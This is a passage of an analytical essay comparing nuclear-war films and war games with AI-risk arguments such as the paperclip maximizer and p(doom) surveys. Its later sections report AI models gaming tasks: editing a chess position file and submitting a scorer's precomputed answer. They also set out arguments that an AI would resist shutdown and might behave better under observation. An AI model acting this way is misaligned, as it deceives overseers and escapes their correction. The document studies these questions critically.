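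Watkins made *The War Game* in a documentary style, with narrators, and shot part of it in Tonbridge. The local police and fire brigade helped him, and a civil defence officer gave technical advice. In the film, the Soviet Union invades West Berlin, the American president orders nuclear retaliation, and England comes under attack. Moria Reviews' *The War Game (1965)* lists what follows: thousands of burn victims, the disposal of the dead, martial law, food riots, and officials who break down under the strain. Kahn had told Congress that survivors would bury their dead, mourn and carry on, but Watkins showed survivors who could barely bury their dead.

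On 26 November 1965 the BBC announced that it would not broadcast the film, calling it "too horrifying for the medium of broadcasting". According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *The War Game*, the BBC was particularly worried about "children, the very old, or the unbalanced". It insisted that it had made the decision itself, without any outside pressure.

The BBC kept *The War Game* off television until July 1985. Its stated reason had some merit, since television reaches people who have not chosen to be frightened, and the BBC did allow the film into cinemas in 1966, after which it won the Oscar for best documentary feature. But a late broadcast with a warning would have dealt with much of the problem.

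### What the officials wrote to each other

Cook (2017), in *Who banned The War Game?*, used Cabinet Office files to reconstruct what happened before the announcement. In early September 1965 Lord Normanbrook, the chairman of the BBC's governors, told Sir Burke Trend, the Cabinet Secretary, that the government ought to look at the film before the BBC decided whether to show it. Normanbrook had been Cabinet Secretary until 1962. He had led the government's secret planning for a nuclear attack on Britain for fifteen years, and had briefed prime ministers on much the same horrors that Watkins wanted to show the public.

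On 8 September Normanbrook and Sir Hugh Greene, the BBC's director-general, had lunch with a minister, Herbert Bowden. According to a note by Bowden's private secretary, both men assumed the decision would be against showing the film. Greene offered to announce, in that case, that the BBC had made the decision itself, and the BBC announced this eleven weeks later.

Trend and four other officials watched the film on 24 September. Three days later he asked his colleagues whether they agreed that, compared with other violent films on television, it was not a "horror" film to which they could object on grounds of public decency. If so, he saw only two possible objections: that the film was inaccurate and misleading, or that showing it would be politically inexpedient. The BBC later gave horror as its public reason for not showing the film, though the officials had begun by doubting that objection.

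Trend complained that Watkins had left out the efforts governments would make to stop a crisis from escalating, and that he was unfair to civil defence. He did not dispute the film's account of what the bombs would do. The historian Matthew Grant, whom Cook quotes, thinks a real attack on that scale would have been worse. The complaint about escalation is reasonable, because it identifies a step in the scenario that may not happen. But Trend was looking for an objection he could use. Cook's shorter account in The Conversation quotes him as writing that the difficulty was "to think of some reason for suppressing the film" that would not seem politically motivated.

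Besides the campaign for nuclear disarmament, officials were worried about civil defence, which the government was reviewing and wanted to spend less on. Watkins's film showed the emergency services coping badly, and Cook points out that viewers might have responded by demanding more money for them instead of demanding that Britain give up the bomb.

Prime Minister Harold Wilson decided on 12 October that the government would offer no view. Trend could pass on officials' opinions privately and suggest that the BBC follow the film with a discussion among "the right people". At a meeting on 5 November, Trend told Normanbrook that the government had no view and then listed the film's defects. Normanbrook told Greene afterwards that "Whitehall will be relieved if the BBC decides not to show it".

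Historians disagree about who was responsible for the ban. Chapman (2006), in *The BBC and the Censorship of The War Game (1965)*, attributes the decision to Normanbrook, with Greene's support. Cook thinks that ministers, civil servants and the BBC were all involved. No document recording the decision itself has turned up. The two views are closer than they sound, because although no minister ordered the ban, the BBC's leaders knew what officials wanted, and ministers were then considering whether to make the BBC carry advertising. Even if Chapman is right about who decided, the BBC's statement that there had been no outside pressure was misleading.

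The deeper worry was the film's effect on morale. Mary Whitehouse, who campaigned to clean up television, had warned Wilson that this effect could be serious, and Cook believes officials feared that a defeatist public would give the Soviet Union an advantage. This is close to the self-fulfilment charge, but it is the opposite of the fear that Kahn would make nuclear war seem bearable. The officials thought Watkins's viewers might find nuclear war so unbearable that they would stop supporting the weapons meant to prevent it.

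Among the objections to his own book, Kahn had listed the view that only governments should study nuclear war, and only in secret. Normanbrook had studied it that way for fifteen years. At the November meeting he acknowledged that Watkins could argue that the public should be made to understand the effects of a nuclear explosion, but he still thought the BBC should not show the film.

### A hundred million viewers

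The American network ABC, by contrast, broadcast *The Day After* on 20 November 1983. In the film, directed by Nicholas Meyer, a nuclear attack destroys Kansas City and the survivors struggle on around the town of Lawrence, Kansas. Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*, puts the audience at about 100 million and says that 62 percent of the households watching television at the time were tuned to the film.

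Conservative groups campaigned against *The Day After* before it aired because they regarded it as an advertisement for the movement to freeze nuclear arsenals. Jerry Falwell's Moral Majority pressured companies not to buy commercials. President Reagan wrote in his diary, which Mental Floss quotes, that ABC had not sold any of the film's 25 advertising slots and that he could see why.

According to Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, Reagan had watched the film at Camp David a month before the broadcast, over his chief of staff's objections. He found it "very effective" and wrote that it left him "greatly depressed". He couldn't tell whether it would help the "anti-nukes". His own reaction was that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to prevent nuclear war.

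People usually quote Reagan's remark that The Day After depressed him and leave out what he said about the deterrent. Freeze campaigners had hoped the film would turn people against nuclear weapons, but it left him convinced that he needed them.

Craig argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. The diary shows that the film affected his mood, but it can't show that he would have kept his old policy without it. Physics World reports that two weeks before the broadcast the Soviets had suspected that a NATO exercise was cover for a real attack. It also reports that the United States was beginning to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Those events alone might have led any president to reconsider his policy that winter.

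After the film, ABC broadcast a discussion chaired by the journalist Ted Koppel. Wilson had suggested much the same for *The War Game*, although Koppel's guests did not all agree with their government. They included the astronomer Carl Sagan, the writer and Holocaust survivor Elie Wiesel, the former defence secretary Robert McNamara and the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger. Kissinger objected that the film only illustrated casualty figures that people had known for decades. He asked whether the country was supposed to make policy by scaring itself to death.

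Kissinger was right that the film could not settle any question of policy. Supporters of deterrence and supporters of a freeze agreed that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe but disagreed about which policy made one less likely, and pictures of burned people in Kansas do not help resolve that disagreement. His complaint that the figures were old news applies better to him than to the audience, because he had studied them for a living, while many viewers had probably never thought through what they meant for a town like their own.

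### What the surveys measured

ABC's decision to broadcast *The Day After* let researchers measure the public's reaction, which the BBC's decision on *The War Game* had left to guesswork. *Before and after The Day After* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) describes random telephone surveys across the United States on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after it. It puts the audience at over 80 million, somewhat below Overpeck's figure. Many people had expected a significant shift in public attitudes, but opinions hardly moved, and the article's subtitle calls the results unexpected.

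The two sets of calls were only a few hours apart, so hardly any other news could have changed people's minds between them. But the film had been controversial for weeks, so people called before the broadcast had already heard about it and may already have changed their minds. A viewer who needed a week to think the film over would also have been counted as unaffected.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, used a longer interval. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards to see how individuals had changed. They asked how much nuclear war was on people's minds and whether people thought their own political actions could help to prevent one. Their results contradicted the impression given by press reports of opinion polls that the film had made no difference. The study was quasi-experimental because they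 did not randomly assign people to watch the film. Those who chose to watch may have already differed from those who did not, so the comparison is weaker than a true experiment.

The two studies can both be right, because a film may make people think about nuclear war more often without changing what they want the government to do. The Nation's *It's Time to Face Up to Our Nuclear Reality* credits the film with an enormous impact on the national conversation, but it could have had that impact without changing people's opinions.

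*The Day After* did not make nuclear war seem more imminent to Americans either, even though scientists were publicising the theory of nuclear winter in the same months. In a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, Powell found that Americans' expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were already falling when the film appeared.

One likely explanation is that the film told people little they did not already believe. In surveys from the period, most people imagined nuclear war as total destruction and did not expect to survive it. *The Day After* is grim, but many of its characters survive the explosions, so in that respect it was milder than what its audience already imagined.

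These findings also give little support to the British officials' fear of 1965. Tens of millions of people watched a dramatized nuclear attack on their own country, at a tense moment in the Cold War, and few turned against deterrence. People in Britain in 1965 had more recent memories of bombing, and Watkins's film is harsher than Meyer's, but this is the closest the officials' prediction ever came to being tested.

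### Proud Prophet

A few months before the broadcast, several hundred American officials and officers had secretly played out a nuclear war in a game the Pentagon called Proud Prophet. War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, by Frank Jones of the US Army War College, describes the game. The idea came from Thomas Schelling, the strategist who had helped Kubrick with the plot of *Dr. Strangelove*. In November 1981 he discussed it with Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They wanted to test the country's actual war plans in a simulated crisis, with the secretary and the chairman making the decisions.

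The game began on 13 June 1983 and ran around the clock for 12 days spread over seven weeks. A blue team followed NATO's existing doctrine. A red team of Americans played the Soviet Union, using Soviet war plans as American experts understood them, and Schelling led the umpires. Weinberger and General John Vessey, by then the chairman, made the final decisions for the blue team through stand-ins. Weinberger thought players would behave differently if they knew he was involved, and that a leak might alarm the Soviets.

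The game started with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital. NATO needed four days to trace the attack. Soviet and allied forces then invaded West Germany and used chemical weapons against NATO's air bases. When the invaders began to break through, Weinberger ordered the use of small nuclear artillery shells, and the red team replied in kind.

The front held for a while, but both sides began using larger weapons, which wrecked ports and bridges across Europe, and then strategic weapons. They aimed these at military targets but also hit cities. The teams explained their actions to each other over a hotline, but neither believed the other. Finally Weinberger ordered the last stage of NATO's doctrine, massive strikes on Soviet forces and cities. Half a billion people died in the game, although neither side's leaders had wanted a nuclear war.

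Kahn, who died that July, had hoped that leaders could stop such a war after losing a few cities. The players in Proud Prophet couldn't stop theirs, even though they had a hotline, a written doctrine of gradual escalation and no real deaths to cloud their judgment.

One game can't show that escalation is inevitable, though Jones mentions war games in 2004 and 2018 that ended similarly. He also concludes from the red team's massive retaliation that the Americans had misunderstood Soviet doctrine, but the game could not establish that because the red team was American too. The game is still useful because NATO's plan worked only if the enemy accepted a ceasefire after a limited nuclear strike, and the Americans playing the enemy did not accept one.

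### How much the game changed

Most of what the public knows about Proud Prophet comes from two men who took part in it. Phillip Karber, Weinberger's strategy adviser, helped create and run the game and described it in a 2022 interview. Paul Bracken, who was there as a chronicler, wrote about it almost thirty years later in *The Second Nuclear Age*. The Pentagon has declassified its own report on the game but blacked out much of it, including the findings and their "real world implications". One legible passage, which confirms part of the story, is a warning that signals one side considers "simple and clear" are hard for the other to understand, even in a game.

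Bracken says that Weinberger and Vessey found many strategic concepts irresponsible or beyond what American forces could do, and immediately rejected them. These included the early use of nuclear weapons and launch on warning (firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before anything has landed). If he is right, few catastrophe scenarios have had as much influence as this game. But NATO's official strategy, which led to half a billion deaths in the game, stayed in force until 1991. Weinberger may have stopped believing in the plan without rewriting it. To find out, historians would need the missing pages, or the war plans from before and after the game.

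There are smaller reasons for caution. A biography of Karber posted online by AFUO (2016), a federation of Ukrainian organisations in Australia, calls Proud Prophet the only war game in which a defence secretary and a chairman of the Joint Chiefs actively took part. Karber directed the game, so he has an interest in its importance. Jones's account also contains a slip. It describes the European part of the Soviet Union as untouched just before the final strikes, although the blue team had already hit a naval base at Baltiysk and an air base near Kaliningrad, both in that region. Karber and Bracken may still be right, but nobody outside the Pentagon can check their accounts.

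### Watching a war and ordering one

Viewers of *The Day After* saw how a nuclear war would end. The secret war game took Weinberger through the orders he would give to reach that end, under a doctrine that looked sensible at each step. This was more useful to know because it identified decisions that could be changed, and Weinberger was one of the few people with the power to change them. Viewers troubled by the film could write to a senator or join the freeze campaign, but the film had not shown them which part of the country's strategy was at fault.

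The evidence about the viewers is stronger than the evidence about the officials, however. Researchers telephoned viewers within hours and found small effects. Nobody surveyed the officials, and the claims of a large effect on them come from people who helped with the game and recalled it decades later. A careful before-and-after study of the Pentagon's planners might also have found little change in their opinions.

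Secrecy also kept relevant facts from the public. Americans argued about *The Day After* that November without knowing that their defence secretary had tried out the official strategy in the summer and reached a worse result than anything in the film. Weinberger had a good reason to keep the game secret while it was under way, but less reason to keep its main result from voters and allies for years afterwards. Similarly, the British public in 1965 did not know that the chairman of the BBC, who thought they should not see *The War Game*, had spent years studying nuclear war.

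### A House of Dynamite

Governments still object to such films, though they now have fewer ways to stop them. In Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite*, released in October 2025, an unidentified enemy fires a nuclear missile at Chicago, and the American interceptors miss it. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the Missile Defense Agency, which runs the interceptors in Alaska and California, called this portrayal inaccurate in an internal memo of 16 October meant to prepare its leaders for questions.

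The defence secretary in *A House of Dynamite* complains that the system cost $50 billion and has only a 50 percent chance of stopping a missile. According to NewsNation's *Pentagon slams Netflix's 'A House of Dynamite' over defense missile portrayal*, the agency wrote that the "fictional interceptors" miss for the sake of drama and claimed that the real ones are 100 percent accurate.

The two figures come from different sets of tests. The agency counted only tests from roughly the past decade. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A House of Dynamite Gets It Right* counts 20 interception attempts over 25 years, about half of which failed, even under simplified conditions. The count also depends on how tests are scored. The agency scored a 2006 test as a hit, but the Pentagon's independent testing office scored it as a failure because the interceptor struck only a glancing blow and did not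 destroy the target.

The film's figure is the safer one to plan with, although the agency could fairly reply that old failures matter less once engineers have fixed their causes. A short perfect record proves little, since a system that works half the time would still have a one in sixteen chance of hitting four targets in a row. A real enemy also would not simplify the conditions.

Bigelow had not consulted the Pentagon. She said she felt the film needed to be "more independent", though former Pentagon staff advised her on set every day (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). The agency's complaint then drew more attention to its test record. A 30 October letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2025), accused the Pentagon of being "dishonest" about the results.

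Trend found nothing wrong with Watkins's account of a nuclear attack and looked for other reasons to keep it off the air. The Missile Defense Agency at least disputed a claim that outsiders could check against the test record, and they did. The test record has no bearing on the film's other premise, that somebody would fire a single missile at Chicago.

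## The paperclip maximizer and the charge of absurdity

Films about nuclear war could draw on real weapons and real towns, but no AI capable of ending human life existed in 2003, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom wanted to explain how one might do so. He chose an example that bore little resemblance to a bomb. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that a superintelligence could have as its sole goal "something completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and would resist any attempt to change that goal. In the scenario he described later in the paper, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

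Bostrom wrote little more than that about the paperclip maximizer. He called the paper a "cartoonish sketch", and the example has none of the places, weapons or casualty figures in Kahn's scenarios. The paper isn't pessimistic, either. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence with a friendly goal would keep it as firmly as the paperclip maximizer kept its own, and he concluded that the safest course was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

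### From paperclips to extinction

The argument starts from the claim that a machine can be extremely intelligent and still have a pointless goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls this the orthogonality thesis and holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) traces the idea to the philosopher David Hume, who held that reason serves the passions and cannot produce one by itself. On this view, a brilliant machine whose goal is to compute digits of pi will never conclude that it is wasting its time, because the work is a waste only by the standard of some other goal.

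Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years, defends this step with a thought experiment. In an interview published as MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI* (2018), he imagined a visitor from another dimension who offers our civilisation a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip. People would get very good at making paperclips. They would also keep growing food, doing research and defending themselves, because all of that would help them keep making paperclips. A machine could reason the same way without the bribe if it always took the action it expected to lead to the most paperclips.

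Food, research and defence would help with almost any project, and a machine would find energy, materials and greater intelligence useful whatever its goal. It would also have a reason to avoid being switched off. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch the coffee and can't do so if it is switched off.

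A sufficiently capable system could do enormous harm without ill will. Yudkowsky wrote in *Paperclip maximizer* that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms it can use for something else".

He also stated the machine's goal mathematically, as the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, so the trillionth paperclip counts for as much as the first. Suppose the machine can either make a million paperclips by working quietly or try to seize the world's steel, with a 99 percent chance that its owners catch and scrap it and a 1 percent chance that it makes a trillion. The second plan yields 10 billion paperclips on average, so the machine chooses it. Much of the danger here comes from the goal having no upper limit. An order for a thousand paperclips would give the machine far less reason to take over the steel industry, though a machine that could never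 be certain of its count might still keep checking.

The example shows how a harmless goal could lead to a catastrophe, but it doesn't show that anyone will build such a machine. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) retells the story and then concedes that being able to build something doesn't mean we should expect to. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) separates a strong form of the thesis, in which intelligence and goals combine freely in any environment, from a weak form, in which each combination is possible in some environment. The weak form is enough to make a paperclip maximizer possible in principle, but it gives no basis for predicting which goals an AI company's training methods will produce. The example also assumes that the machine is powerful. Bostrom's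 reasons for expecting the first superintelligence to overcome all resistance are separate from the example.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers a colleague who thought the paperclip maximizer might come to see preserving ecosystems as a worthier goal. Häggström replied that its goal would then never have been simply to make paperclips, but to make them until it found something better to do. He allowed that it might change its goal under an ultimatum from a more powerful AI. His reply is correct by definition, but Yudkowsky had told Harris that definitions can't settle what a real system does, and had also granted that people's values change as they grow wiser. So a critic can accept Häggström's reply and still doubt that real AI systems will have goals as rigid as the maximizer's.

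### Why paperclips

According to an early version of *Paperclip maximizer*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, making paperclips suited the thought experiment because nobody is likely to build a machine with that goal and because it carries little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. If the machine had been built to win wars, readers would have blamed the generals. Bostrom thought that treating superintelligence as if it were human led to many mistakes, and it is hard to attribute hatred or ambition to a machine that makes paperclips.

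The computer scientist Scott Aaronson went further and objected to calling a paperclip maximizer a psychopath. The word describes someone who departs from human norms, and those norms never applied to the machine, just as they don't apply to a nuclear weapon. Michael Shermer did bring human psychology into the story, arguing in Scientific American in 2017 that a computer could "want" to convert the world into paperclips only if it had emotions. This objection depends too much on the word "want". Yudkowsky's machine repeatedly calculates which action leads to the most paperclips, which is a factual question, and then takes that action. It can do this without emotions, just as a chess program can choose moves without them.

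The example stopped many readers from picturing an evil machine, but they often pictured a silly factory accident instead. Yudkowsky told Harris that people had distorted the story as they passed it on. As he remembers it, he first mentioned paperclips in reply to someone who thought that humans should not stand in the way of whatever smarter beings chose to create. He worried that an AI would end up with a "randomly rolled" goal that happened to be best satisfied by tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. Nobody asks for paperclips in his version, and he thinks Google's engineers would never be foolish enough to give an AI that order. He expects that they would try to give it a good goal and fail, because doing so is technically difficult.

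The record supports only part of this. The earliest known message dates from March 2003, a few months before Bostrom presented his paper. In it, Yudkowsky mentions an AI devoted to making endless paperclips but does not explain how it got that goal. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* entry first credited Bostrom, and its edit history shows that a later editor credited conversations between the two men instead. The current version, *Squiggle maximizer (formerly paperclip maximizer)*, credits Yudkowsky and renames the machine after the tiny molecular shapes in his version.

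Readers are only partly to blame for the factory. Bostrom's programmers make a design mistake, which is close to Yudkowsky's meaning, but a few lines later Bostrom warns us to be careful what we wish for "because we might get it". That is the moral of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Walsh (2026) uses the comparison in *AI's 'King Midas' problem* to describe the danger of giving a powerful AI a badly thought-out instruction.

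The two versions call for different remedies. If the danger is a carelessly worded instruction, people can word their instructions better or build a machine that checks what they meant. But if training can give a system a goal nobody chose, better wording won't help, and the makers may not know that anything has gone wrong.

### Too clever to misunderstand

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case that the story is absurd. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he called such scenarios "self-refuting" because they require people who are brilliant enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require an AI that can rearrange matter at will but misunderstands a simple request. He argued that working out what a speaker intends is part of intelligence, so engineers could not forget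 to install it.

This is a good objection to the factory version, and the behavior of AI systems has since given it some support. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) told language models that they were a superintelligence with control of robots and orders to make as many paperclips as possible. They could either take over the world economy or use a reasonable amount of resources. The models chose reasonable use in every attempt, even when the prompt claimed that human survival depended on taking over the economy. The paper grants that this doesn't prove the scenario impossible. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host remarked to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that GPT-4 understands human values and doesn't seem like a paperclip maximizer.

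The usual reply is that understanding a wish doesn't mean wanting to fulfil it. A con man understands very well what his victim wants. Yudkowsky thinks a machine could know everything about what is good and go on making paperclips. Pinker partly supports this himself when he argues in the same essay that a superintelligence would have no reason to enslave anyone, since "being smart is not the same as wanting something". If intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power, it needn't bring a desire to do what people meant either. Pinker can still say that engineers will supply the right desires, but then his case depends on their skill rather than on the nature of intelligence.

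*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) is more consistent and rejects any separation of knowledge from values. It calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" because they assume the two are independent, as classical decision theory does from the outset. If that assumption is wrong for the systems companies actually build, the first step of the paperclip argument fails for those systems, even if knowledge and values can be independent in principle.

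Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, relied more on the good sense of engineers. In a 2019 exchange with Russell (*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*), he said that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards. He added that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no reason to preserve itself, and you can turn it off. Asked about Bostrom's example in a later interview, which AIPressRoom reposted, LeCun compared a system without guardrails to a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine and no brakes. He acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated the kind of AI he proposed to build instead. Russell would agree that safeguards are necessary, but he worries that nobody knows how to make them. TurnTrout, in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*,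 found good points on both sides of the 2019 exchange and warned that it might disorient a newcomer.

Their stronger argument is about testing. LeCun pointed out in TIME's *Yann LeCun* that nobody put a thousand passengers on the first transatlantic jet without testing it, and that airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering. Pinker notes that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent from their peaks. If AI improves gradually and its makers can correct each failure before the next model, the sudden disaster in the story becomes much less likely. But engineers learned a good deal about airliners by investigating crashes, and nobody would be left to investigate an extinction. Unlike a jet, an AI system might also be able to detect that it was being tested, and might behave better while its makers were watching.

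Pinker (2019), in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now*, also accused Russell of a "two-step", imagining a technology without obvious safeguards and then announcing that we must have safeguards. This is a fair complaint if the safeguards were coming anyway. But if engineers add them partly because a story about paperclips frightened them, the story was useful. It would be an example of Merton's suicidal prophecy, and the resulting safety wouldn't show that it was foolish.

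### Corporations as maximizers

In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang discussed Elon Musk's version of the story, in which an AI told to pick strawberries covers the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang thought this described technology companies well, since they already pursue growth with little regard for the damage. He suggested that their founders imagined superintelligence as ruthless because ruthless competition was what they knew. Engelsberg Ideas' *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (2026) likewise argues that the paperclip example reveals more about our intuitions and fears than about AI.

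Bostrom had considered part of this in 2003, when he wrote that corporations are not superintelligences, because they are too loosely integrated to count as a single intellect and are worse than individual people at many things. That matters for the third step of the argument. A government could stop a company that wanted to turn the Earth into strawberry fields, and the company would need its staff, banks and suppliers to cooperate, whereas the imagined AI needs nobody's cooperation.

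Chiang's comparison supports the first two steps. A tobacco company employs many intelligent people, bears its customers no malice, seeks money and political influence because they help it sell cigarettes, and kills many smokers. Chiang may also be right about where the founders' fear came from, but a belief can be true even if people's own bad habits led them to it. The distraction charge is the stronger part of his essay, because companies are doing this kind of damage now and governments already know how to regulate them.

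### A game and some anecdotes

In October 2017 the game designer Frank Lantz released *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game in which the player is the AI. It begins with a button that makes one paperclip. The player sells the clips, buys machines to make more, and gains people's trust with useful inventions, including a cure for cancer, then uses that trust to get more computing power. Eventually the humans disappear from the game, and the player sends out probes to turn the rest of the universe into paperclips. Players take each step because it raises the number at the top of the screen, and many are slow to notice that the humans are gone. The game makes instrumental convergence easier to grasp than papers do, but Lantz wrote the rules so that the takeover would succeed.

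Yudkowsky called the game "lovely", though it used the factory version of the story, which he disowned. A commenter on the technology site LWN (2023) linked to the game to explain his worry that computers do what we tell them rather than what we mean. He had no idea how to solve the problem and hoped someone else would.

The TED AI Show's *The magic intelligence in the sky* (2025) credits Yudkowsky's circle with persuading Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superintelligence could threaten humanity, and discusses the paperclip maximizer among the thought experiments behind that fear. It adds that Musk and Altman missed Yudkowsky's main message, that people should not build superintelligence yet. This account and the LWN comment are both anecdotes, and neither separates the effect of the paperclip maximizer from that of everything else these people had read. The surveys around *The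 Day After* tried to isolate the effect of that film.

Journalists have long been drawn to the example and slightly embarrassed by it. Innovation Toronto's *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control* introduces it by admitting that, as doomsday scenarios go, it "does not sound terribly frightening". IFLScience's *How A Super-Intelligent AI Designed To Make Paperclips Could End Up Killing* (2026) tells readers that some AIs "might just want to make office equipment". ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists paperclip factories third, after an unstoppable disease and nuclear war. It also quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI risk council, dismissing such arguments as "sci-fi" that appeals to a "childish style of thinking" and helps laboratories to recruit. He doesn't identify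 the step that fails, but his reaction shows the risk of a silly example, which is that people who reject the paperclips may think they have dealt with the argument.

### Agents that cheat

By 2025 writers who wanted a less fanciful example could point to real systems. That February, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that when it told AI models to beat a strong chess program, some edited the file that recorded the position so that their opponent was losing. In June METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, reported that it had given OpenAI's o3 model a task to make some code run faster. The model found the answer that the scoring program had already calculated and submitted that. When METR asked, the models could say that users would not want such tricks.

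METR's result bears on Pinker's objection because these systems understood what people meant well enough to describe it, yet did something else. The result also weakens the reassurance in *SciFi-Benchmark*, which recorded the answers that models chose, because a model whose answers condemn cheating may still cheat on a task. The cheating resembles Yudkowsky's version of the paperclip maximizer more than the factory version, since nobody told o3 to look for the scoring program's answer. Its training had probably rewarded high scores regardless of how o3 achieved them.

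Still, cheating on a programming task is far less extreme than dismantling the Earth. The tricks served a single task and stopped when it ended. They don't show that the models had a lasting goal or sought power outside the test. The researchers also caught them by reading the logs. An engineer can reasonably attribute the cheating to a badly guarded test and guard the next one better. The cheating shows that a capable system can pursue something its makers did not intend, but not whether such a system could ever have both the aim and the means to defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

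Recent warnings often leave out the paperclips. The main claims of *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), co-written with Yudkowsky, are that AI will not stop at human ability, that superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be wrong, and that this would be lethal. The Associated Press explains misalignment by describing AI models that act without authorisation, coordinate with one another or evade oversight. These descriptions are harder to laugh at, but they don't explain how everyone would die. Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had tried to convey such scenarios at length.

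## p(doom) and the objection to putting a number on extinction

Someone can give AI a 10% chance of killing everyone without explaining how it would happen. Critics of the paperclip scenario could point to a weak step in it, but a percentage has no steps, so critics object instead that nobody could know such a number.

### From a forum comment to the newspapers

The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to write "p(doom)", in a comment on LessWrong in 2009. The p is standard mathematical notation for probability. For years the term was shorthand, and partly a dark joke, among people who already argued about AI risk. It became widely known in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and two of the field's most eminent researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn the public.

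That May, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. It said reducing the risk should be "a global priority" and grouped AI with pandemics and nuclear war, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Hundreds of people signed, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no probability, which probably helped it attract signatures, because people who put the risk at 1% or at 90% could all sign.

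It also gave reporters an obvious question. By December The New York Times was calling p(doom) a "morbid new statistic", as the journalist Shendruk recalls in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026). Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said hers was about 15%. According to Axios, the insiders' debate suddenly began to matter to lawmakers, investors and millions of other people in September 2026.

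### What the surveys asked

Katja Grace has run the best-known survey four times since 2016, and she explains its methods in the *FAQ* of the research group AI Impacts. In autumn 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading venues for AI research. About 15% (2,778 people) took part, and the results came out in January 2024.

Grace's team asked researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", randomly giving each one of three versions of the question. In the first, researchers estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause this outcome, and the median answer was 5%. The second added a limit of 100 years, and the median was also 5%. The third covered only cases caused by people's inability to control AI, and the median was 10%.

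Those medians are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could end humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. Different people answered each version of the question, so possibly no one contradicted himself, and medians tend to jump between round numbers. Still, it is a bad sign that the narrower question got the higher answer.

The researchers also disagreed widely. When the question had no time limit, the median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

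Critics suspected that worried researchers had been more willing to answer the survey. Grace checked this by looking only at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Their median was also 5%. This is good evidence that worried researchers did not inflate the result. But if people who have barely considered the question give the same answer as everyone else, the answer may depend little on expertise.

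In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, some of them experts on particular dangers and others "superforecasters", who had excellent records of predicting ordinary events. Shendruk reports that the highest group median for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 4.75%, among specialists in existential risk, and that answers in nearly every group ranged from 0% to about 75%. According to Kauk, the superforecasters' and experts' estimates differed roughly tenfold. It isn't obvious which group to believe, because the superforecasters had earned their reputations on questions that are settled fairly soon, while many of the experts had chosen their field because the danger worried them.

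Both exercises are now dated, since the tournament took place before GPT-4 came out and Grace's 2023 survey only months afterwards. The newest survey of researchers measured support for slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, not p(doom). More than half of those questioned were in favour, as Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026). A researcher could hold that view with a p(doom) of 2% or 60%, or because of dangers unrelated to extinction.

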